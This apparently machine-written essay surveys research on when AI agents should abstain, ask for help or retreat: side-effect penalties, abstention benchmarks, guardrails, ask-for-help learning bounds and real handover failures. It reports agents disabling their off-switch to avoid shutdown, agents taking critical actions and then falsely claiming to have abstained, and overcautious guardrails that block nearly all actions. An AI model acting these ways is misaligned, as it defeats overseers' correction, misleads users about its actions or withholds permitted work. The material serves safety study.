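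where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still achieve the i-th of a set of other goals, which may be random. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so it has a large penalty. Doing nothing has a penalty of zero.

The result depends on the baseline, which is what the designer compares the agent's actions with. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small simulated worlds.

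- **The starting state.** A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so agents with two of the three penalties tested took the sushi off the belt.
- **Inaction since the start.** A vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.
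- **Stepwise inaction.** The comparison is with doing nothing instead of the latest action only. Agents with this baseline avoided both mistakes.

Turner and colleagues also use stepwise inaction, and point out that it never penalizes not acting. That is convenient before a task begins, but it gives the wrong answer halfway through. Once the agent has cancelled the 9:00 flight, stepwise inaction compares stopping with doing nothing from a state in which the traveller already has no ticket. The two are the same, so the agent incurs no penalty for abandoning her. Either of the other baselines would penalize the missing ticket, because she had one at the start and would have kept it if the agent had never acted.

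The penalty for stranding her therefore has to come earlier, at cancellation, and that works only if the comparison extends far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Comparing the two options one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, because the agent would still be running at that point either way. Comparing with the shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards, which is 250 for their γ of 0.996. Their agents that compared outcomes only one step ahead disabled the switch.

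Both groups fix this by simulating what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and comparing that with doing nothing from the start. In the traveller's case, if the agent cancels first, the simulation ends on Friday with no flight, so the penalty is large. This is also the right test for a fallback, since a trigger could stop the agent after any step. But in a learning agent, the reward for finishing the task can outweigh the penalty, so a guardrail would have to require the action to pass the test.

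Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent driving on a winding road, where it leads to a crash at almost any moment. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they say it is hard to define without reference to the task.

People's reliance on an agent creates a similar problem even when nothing is moving. If an agent agrees on Monday to check the traveller in on Thursday and then does nothing, she will miss the deadline. If it had refused, she would have checked in herself. A specification that forbids only the harm the system causes should therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never accepted the task. By that standard, inaction is safe until the agent accepts the task, but afterwards it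 needs the same scrutiny as any other choice.

### Do agents stop in time?

If stopping is safe only at certain points, an agent has to recognise a problem before it passes the last of them. AgentAbstain measures this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should do one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two conflicting records, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% right.

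Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. It correctly abstained on 79% of the tasks that called for it, compared with 65% for Gemini, but completed fewer of the tasks it should have done. On average, models were right 81% of the time when they should act and 59% when they should abstain.

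Failing to notice the problem explains only part of this. In the categories where the problem appeared only while the agent was working, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Models also weren't noticeably more careful when an action would change something: they refused in 63% of tasks that involved such actions and 62% of tasks that only asked for a report.

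The failures also differ in how much damage they do. When agents should have abstained, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they withheld the action but never told the user, and in 19.7% they went ahead with it. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, agents took the critical action and then claimed to have abstained. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three others tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

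These percentages measure how often agents stop at the right moment, on artificial tasks that each model attempted once. The benchmark treats abstaining as the right answer in every second half, so it doesn't test situations like the hotel room, where holding back can also do harm.

Newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much because the test has changed. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 pairs in which the request stays the same but a change in the environment makes the task impossible. It also improves the agent's harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The improved harness checks whether the evidence justifies going on, compares conflicting sources, and verifies constraints together before any consequential action. Luo and colleagues developed it on GPT-5.6 Luna, then used it unchanged with 19 other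 models.

| Model | Both halves right, basic harness | Both halves right, improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 48.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% on AgentAbstain and 35.0% on the new test, so a score of 70% on the new test is probably a larger advance than it appears from the raw scores. Telling the agent to abstain when appropriate helped little. For GPT-5.6 Luna, such a prompt raised correct abstentions from 62% to 68% but lowered completed tasks from 68% to 63%. The improved harness raised correct abstentions to 83% and completed tasks to 77%, but it roughly doubled the cost of a typical model.

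Even with the improved harness, GPT-6 Astra failed to abstain on 8.3% of the impossible tasks, or one in twelve. That is a large improvement on earlier agents, but a designer who needs a failure rate near the water plant's 1 in 10,000 can't rely on the model alone to recognise problems.

### Pausing before the next call

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents push ahead because developers reward them for it. They cite a finding that graders for web agents give abstaining the same score, zero, as leaking a user's card details. They propose "informed abstention", a pause triggered by any of three kinds of gap, which blocks the agent's next tool call, identifies what is missing and starts a specific recovery.

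- **Specification.** The call lacks information that the tool requires. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent has to ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- **Verification.** The agent can't confirm something the next step depends on, such as whether the last payment went through. It runs one limited check, then either continues or hands over to a person.
- **Authority.** The step would create a commitment or make a major change that the user has not explicitly approved. The agent explains the consequences and requests approval.

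The requirements of each tool and the operator's policy determine when to pause. The trigger therefore does not depend on the model's confidence, which is an advantage when the inference is in doubt. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, enforcing the pauses at run time blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, and usability on authorised scenarios was between 75% and 92%. Usability of 75% would annoy many users, although Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that designers can adjust the balance between safety and usability.

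Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, shows that false warnings can also make agents abstain needlessly.

Blocking the next call does not undo earlier calls. The traveller asked for the cancellation and the agent has her booking number, so cancelling the 9:00 flight has no specification or authority gap. The agent pauses only after cancelling, when it tries to book the full flight. To protect her, the cancellation tool would need an extra precondition that she already has a replacement.

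### Booking before cancelling

That precondition can be the basis of a design for the travel agent. The agent keeps the traveller in possession of at least one valid ticket throughout. Suppose that a ticket for the 13:00 flight costs $180 and is refundable for 24 hours, and that the traveller has authorised the agent to spend that much temporarily. The agent then works in this order:

1. Find a window seat on the 13:00 flight.
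2. Buy the ticket.
3. Retrieve the booking from the airline's own records and check the name, date and seat.
4. Cancel the 9:00 ticket.

The agent has to secure the free seat, not just find it, before cancelling, because another passenger could buy it first. The table shows what happens if a trigger stops the agent at each point.

| What the traveller has | Retreat | Available until |
|---|---|---|
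| Only the 9:00 ticket | Leave it alone | The flight on Friday |
| The 9:00 ticket, and perhaps another (the airline has not confirmed the purchase) | Keep the 9:00 ticket and refund the other if it exists | 24 hours after the purchase |
| Both tickets | Refund the 13:00 ticket | 24 hours after the purchase |
| Only the 13:00 ticket | Leave it alone | The flight on Friday |
| No ticket, after cancelling first | None | |

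The general rule is to take a step only if a verified retreat exists from every state that the step could lead to. With T for the engineers' list of explanations, as in the test for the water plant's fallback, an action is allowed in state s only if, for every possible next state s′,

max over τ in T of P(harm | retreat from s′, τ) ≤ limit

The possible next states must include those caused by lost replies and failed calls. Cancelling first breaks the rule because it could leave the traveller with no ticket and a full flight. Cancelling at step 4 leaves her with either one ticket or two, so the rule allows it. The rule would have blocked the early cancellations that Liu and colleagues observed, whether or not the models had noticed the contradiction in their instructions. Black-Box Simplex uses the same idea, letting a controller act only when it has a permanently safe plan in reserve. Here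 the idea is applied to a system that has no equivalent of braking.

This protection costs the traveller $180 if the refund fails, so the limit has to treat a wasted fare as acceptable and a missed trip as harm. The list T also needs to include the airline's less obvious rules. For example, holding both tickets is not safe if the airline automatically cancels one of two bookings in the same name.

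The rule also protects only the condition it states. If the agent misunderstands "Friday" and buys a ticket for the wrong week, the traveller has a valid ticket at every step but ends up with one she can't use. Asking her to confirm the new booking before step 4 would catch the mistake. She can take her time, because she holds both tickets until then.

Her time is not unlimited, though, and neither is the agent's approval to continue. It should run out while the retreat is still possible:

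approval ends = earliest expiry of anything the retreat needs − time the retreat takes

If the agent bought the ticket at 14:10 on Tuesday and a refund can take ten minutes, the approval ends at 14:00 on Wednesday. If the traveller hasn't replied by then, the agent refunds the 13:00 ticket and she flies at 9:00. Asking a person is therefore a safe default for almost a day, because the agent has already planned what to do if no reply comes. The approval for the cancellation itself should end much sooner, perhaps five minutes after the check in step 3, in case the airline changes the booking.

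Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose similar limits for agents in general. Their "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use and the longest it may run before the next checkpoint. When conditions fall outside the range engineers certified the system for, it restricts the plan, hands over to a person or moves to a minimal risk condition. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, but a clinical procedure has closed one. The system blocks that visit and lets the others go ahead. Abstaining from one part of a plan is often safer than dropping all of it, provided the remaining parts don't depend on the missing one.

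Software separate from the language model should check the fallback actions, because the model can invent a refund policy just as it can overlook a full flight. Misra and colleagues' format for industrial advice is a possible starting point. It includes a record of each proposed action's evidence, reversibility, fallback, and recovery, and an action that fails any of five essential checks is ineligible. For the travel agent, the software could also confirm the refund terms directly with the airline.

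### Tasks with no retreat

This design suits tasks in which the agent can set up the new arrangement before giving up the old one. For example, the agent can make a new booking before cancelling the old one, keep the earlier version of a document while editing it, or leave an old program running until its replacement has passed its tests. Each of these temporarily requires extra money, storage or computing power.

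It does not cover an irreversible step that has no replacement to secure, such as sending a message, publishing a document or paying a stranger. The agent can still do all the reversible work first, such as drafting the message, and leave the irreversible step until the end. Then only that last decision relies on the doubtful inference, and a person or a slower method can concentrate on it. If the message is urgent, however, leaving it unsent may be harmful too, and the agent faces the same problem as with the hotel room at 17:50.

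A retreat that is safe for one agent can also fail when many agents need it at once. A help desk that can take over any single booking within ten minutes may need hours if a fault in a widely used model makes 500 agents hand over together. The time in the approval formula should therefore reflect how long a handover takes when the help desk is overloaded.

The design is weakest when no single step causes the harm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) studies systems for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming distressed pupils at school. Harm in these settings is difficult to reverse and often builds up gradually, through replies that are each acceptable but together draw the system into an inappropriate role or escalate someone's distress. A check before each reply may find a retreat every time,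 since the system could always end the conversation. But after weeks of daily contact, ending it abruptly may hurt a child who has come to depend on the system. The paper notes that guardrails trade breadth of coverage against strength of enforcement. Verified retreats offer strong enforcement, but only where engineers can define the harm and identify the step that would cause it.

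## How often would the system abstain?

In scientific software that checks its own inferences, a first check flags between 5% and 48% of cases, depending on the problem. Slower methods then resolve most of those, leaving at most 3.3% of all cases unresolved. A guardrail with a strict limit on harm would probably abstain more often, because it needs more accurate posteriors and has less time to compute them.

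### Counts from an inference cascade

Li and colleagues ran their cascade, which moves from a network to reweighting and then to Markov chains, on 34,526 datasets from four problems. The first problem is to infer the shape of a distribution of extreme values, and the second is to infer how ten inputs affect a yes-or-no outcome. The other two use real data, from mice responding to stimuli and from people making quick choices in an online test.

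| Problem | Datasets | Flagged at the first check | Sent to Markov chains | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 48% | 12% | 3.3% |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 15% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Human choices | 15,000 | 10% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The first check flags 5% of ordinary datasets by design. The test data for the yes-or-no problem came from the same distribution as the training data, so the 5% flagged there are all false alarms, and Li and colleagues note that the network's rejected posteriors looked good. For the extreme values, they simulated test data from a prior twice as wide as the training prior to imitate a change in conditions, so the 48% mostly results from how far they moved the data. With real data, the rates were 10% and 15%.

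Reweighting produced usable inferences for between 55% and 93% of the flagged datasets, and Markov chains did so for most of the rest. The final column comes closest to an abstention rate. It is 0.8% for human choices. At that rate, a water plant that makes one decision an hour would abstain about once every five days.

The plant's rule stops its Markov chains after 45 seconds, though. In the human-choices problem, the chains took an average of 47 seconds for each dataset that reached them, and 80% of the total running time. Many of those cases would run out of time at the plant, and the abstention rate would rise from 0.8% towards 4.5%, or about once a day.

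The standard of accuracy was also looser than a guardrail's. As a rule of thumb, Li and colleagues count a posterior as good if its distributions for single parameters overlap with the correct ones by at least 80% on average. A posterior that left out the plant's faulty sensor would pass, with an overlap of 98%. If a dataset passes the first check, the cascade accepts it without using its importance weights. For high-stakes uses, Li and colleagues suggest putting every dataset through reweighting, as the plant's rule does. This would probably expose some failures that are missing from these counts.

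All four models are small, with three to ten parameters. Li and colleagues warn that networks may struggle with more than about ten, so the rates could be much higher for a world model with thousands of random choices.

### Gravitational waves

In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used a network and reweighting to analyse gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time detected from merging black holes. For each merger, they drew 100,000 possible explanations from the network, with different masses and distances, for example. The sample efficiency is the effective sample size (ESS) of the weights divided by the number of draws. Its median across 42 mergers was 10.9% with one model of the signal and 4.4% with another.

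An illustrative efficiency cut-off of 1%, which corresponds to an ESS of 1,000, would flag 4 of the 42 mergers (10%) with the first model and 8 (19%) with the second. Only two mergers fall below the cut-off with both models. One merger had an efficiency of 15.2% with the first model and 0.2% with the second for the same detector data. Many of the flags therefore probably reflect how well each network learned its model rather than anything unusual about the merger.

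The two mergers that fall below it with both models are more suspicious. One recording contains a detector glitch, and both models may describe the signal poorly. The other may be random noise. Dax and colleagues also tested a recording that contained a glitch and no signal. Its efficiency was about 0.001%, so a single draw carried almost all the weight.

Escalation is less useful here than in the cascade. With the second model, reweighting took about 10 hours per merger, but standard samplers would need several months. If an agent needed the answer within a day, it would have to abstain in nearly every flagged case.

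### Small rates over many decisions

Long tasks give an agent many chances to abstain. If it abstains with probability a at each of n independent decisions, then

P(at least one abstention) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If an agent abstains in 1% of decisions, the chance of at least one abstention in 100 decisions is 63%. To finish 95% of 100-step tasks without interruption, it could abstain in only about 1 decision in 2,000. That rate is lower than the unresolved rate in three of Li and colleagues' four problems.

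Abstentions may also cluster, because a blocked sensor or a change in the water source affects many hours in a row. If the plant still abstains in 1% of hours, but always for 20 hours at a time, the chance of any abstention in a given 100 hours falls from 63% to about 6%. However, the plant's tank holds only four hours' supply, so each episode would outlast it. A designer therefore needs to know how long abstentions last as well as how common they are.

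### Most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 inference in 200 fails, and the trigger detects 90% of failures but raises an alarm for 5% of sound inferences. The table shows what happens in 10,000 inferences.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The inference failed | 45 | 5 |
| The inference was sound | 498 | 9,452 |

Only 45 of the 543 alarms, or about 8%, are right. In general, with π for the share of inferences that fail, s for the share of failures detected and f for the false-alarm rate,

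share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The trigger is still useful, because failures drop from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,900 among the cases in which the system acts. But the system abstains in 5.4% of cases, and in most of those acting would have been fine. Whether the trigger is worthwhile depends on how much harm the fallback does when the system abstains unnecessarily.

As inference becomes more reliable, a larger share of the alarms are false. If engineers improve the sampler until only 1 inference in 2,000 fails, the system still abstains in about 5% of cases, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. An operator who has investigated 100 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one.

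Reducing false alarms is the best way to raise the share of alarms that are right. Raising detection from 90% to 99% increases that share only from 8% to 9%, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% increases it to 47%. A second stage can also help by clearing false alarms. In the yes-or-no problem, where all the alarms were false, reweighting cleared 88% of them. If a second stage did as well here without clearing any real failures, more than 40% of the remaining alarms would be right.

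### A guardrail that rejects almost everything

A guardrail can also abstain often because it counts too many theories as plausible. An example is the game from Bengio and colleagues in which too high a reward causes an explosion. Each of the ten actions has some combination of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and learns from its rewards over at most 25 turns.

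One of their guardrails ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it, then blocks an action if the risk exceeds the limit under any theory it kept. At the start, when all the weights are equal, it keeps about 1/α theories, which is ten for an α of 0.1 and 1,000 for an α of 0.001. Those 1,000 are almost certain to include lists in which nearly every feature gives a reward, and under these most actions look explosive.

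Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rejected almost all actions when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. Raising the limit on risk didn't solve the problem, because the guardrail usually overestimated the risk. A looser limit was also dangerous, since even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

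If the guardrail rejected all ten actions, the episode ended. The agent lost its future rewards, but nothing exploded, so abstaining was always safe. A water plant can't safely stop this way, because the town still needs water in the next hour.

Ending the episode also hides what happens to an overcautious system that has to carry on. The guardrail becomes less cautious only as new data rule out the alarming theories, and a system that takes no actions may receive no such data. If the plant holds its dose every time a higher one looks risky, it gets no data about higher doses and could keep abstaining for the same reason indefinitely.

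Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. A mentor's answer settles the current case and provides data, so the agent should need to ask less often over time. Several groups have tried to prove this.

### When can asking become rare?

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning. For each question, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer. The probability that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must be small, and there must be a fixed limit on how often it outputs "I don't know".

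With a finite list of candidate rules and no noise, the learner can use El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of answering only when all the remaining rules agree and asking otherwise. Each request eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with 1,000 candidates asks at most 999 times, however long it runs. If it followed the majority of the remaining rules instead, each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so it would make at most nine mistakes. That would be an excellent record for a spam filter, but at the plant a single mistake could poison the town, and avoiding all nine can take about a hundred requests for each mistake avoided.

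In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) allow the mentor to be stochastic and the environment to change in any way, with no resets. Their agent tries to imitate the mentor. It keeps a posterior over models of the mentor and selects the most plausible ones with the same α rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

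Suppose two models of the plant's operator are plausible. In one, she holds the dose 90% of the time and raises it 10% of the time. In the other, she holds it 60% of the time and raises it 40% of the time. The agent takes each of these actions with the lower of its two probabilities, so it holds with probability 60%, raises with probability 10% and asks with the remaining 30%. As the models' probabilities get closer, it asks less often.

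Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the requests. With θₜ for the probability of asking at step t, |A| for the number of actions and w for the prior weight of the correct model of the mentor,

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum covers all future steps, so the probability of asking has to shrink, although the total number of requests can still be infinite. The bound implies that the expected number of requests in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). If the agent runs 1,000 times as long, the limit on the expected number is 100 times as high.

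A smaller α makes the agent safer, because the correct model stays among the selected ones with probability at least 1 − α/w. But the upper limit on requests for help grows as 1/α³. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considers 531,441 models of her, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried her an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so the imitator requested help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

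For this example, the right-hand side of the formula is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum on the left can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps, so the theorem places no useful limit on the number of requests in these runs. The low number is an experimental result on a simple problem. The proof also requires the agent's list to include the correct model of the mentor, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

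### Keep asking or cause a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a posterior. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them and learns only from the mentor's answers. It can generalise from one case to another because similar situations call for similar actions. With x and x′ for two situations, m(x) for the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in x,

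|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Suppose L is 1% per degree at the plant, and the operator approves a dose when the water is at 10°C. Using that dose at 10.5°C can then increase the chance of catastrophe by at most half a percentage point compared with her own choice at that temperature.

Even with this assumption, the agent generally can't stop asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero, there are cases in which its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, although the mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which action is safe in one section gives no information about the others.

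Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent never gets an answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time, which leads to around 450,000 wrong actions. The average risk from each is only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

Asking can become rare if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. They then require one of two further conditions:

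- The set has a finite VC dimension, and new situations are not too concentrated. No group of situations may be more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be if all situations were equally probable, for some fixed σ.
- The set has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of flexibility. An adversary may then choose the situations.

Their agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, updates the weights by asking the mentor for help at random moments, and uses them to propose an action. It then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks for help. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits the danger of each one. As the planned running time grows, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent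 asks for help go to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers the upper bound on the number of requests. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound for T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), compared with T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper. The table shows how many times longer the agent has to run before the bound on the share of steps with a request halves, ignoring logarithms.

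| Numbers describing each situation | 2024 guarantee | 2025 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 trillion | 4 million |
| 100 | 10¹²¹ | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The cause is the number of answers needed to cover a space with many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. These are upper limits, so an agent might need far fewer requests in practice, but with 100 measurements the theorem gives no reason to expect that within any realistic time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded cases could greatly improve the bounds.

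The 2025 paper also shows that a cautious agent can still be useful. The earlier agent only had to avoid catastrophe, while the new one also has to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, in a world where some actions are irreversible. The method doesn't need to change. Because the agent never observes the risks, its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption. One such definition counts an action as catastrophic if it leads to different situations than the mentor's action would have. An agent that avoids such actions usually ends up in the same kinds of situation as the mentor, where it can collect similar rewards.

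Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect test for unfamiliar cases. Existing tests are far from perfect. The agent must also observe its situation completely, so the theorem doesn't cover a plant where a double-strength delivery has gone undetected.

In all these models, the number of requests matters, but the mentor always answers before the agent has to act.

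### Users who give up and helpers who fall behind

Hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps, which are already in use, frequently hand control back to the user. They adjust insulin automatically based on glucose sensor readings, although the user still has to enter meals. The first one on the market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, leaves automatic mode when, for example, it can't rely on the sensor. Before doing so, it can deliver insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, which gives the user time to correct the problem or take over.

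*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people who used this pump. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode after three months, and 46% had stopped after a year, mainly because of problems with the sensor. Each handover was probably safe, since controlling a pump by hand was already normal treatment. But when a user gives up on automatic mode, coverage falls to zero, even for the hours in which the automatic controller would have worked well. A designer who estimates coverage only from how often the trigger fires will miss this loss.

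Waymo's driverless cars sent too many requests for help at once when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a backlog of requests formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

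Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each car normally asks for help once every ten hours, and a remote worker takes one minute to answer. The cars make 100 requests an hour, and five workers can answer 300. If a power cut makes every car ask for help after every six minutes of driving, the five workers can still answer only 300 requests an hour. Once the queue has built up, each car waits more than three hours for an answer. The company would need about 170 workers to keep up.

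Nobody could have predicted this from the average rate of requests. If one day in 1,000 is like the power cut, the long-run average barely changes, even though almost the whole fleet stands still that day. The cars also tend to fail together because they run the same software and meet the same dark traffic lights. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the requests in the next power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could still make hundreds of cars request help at once.
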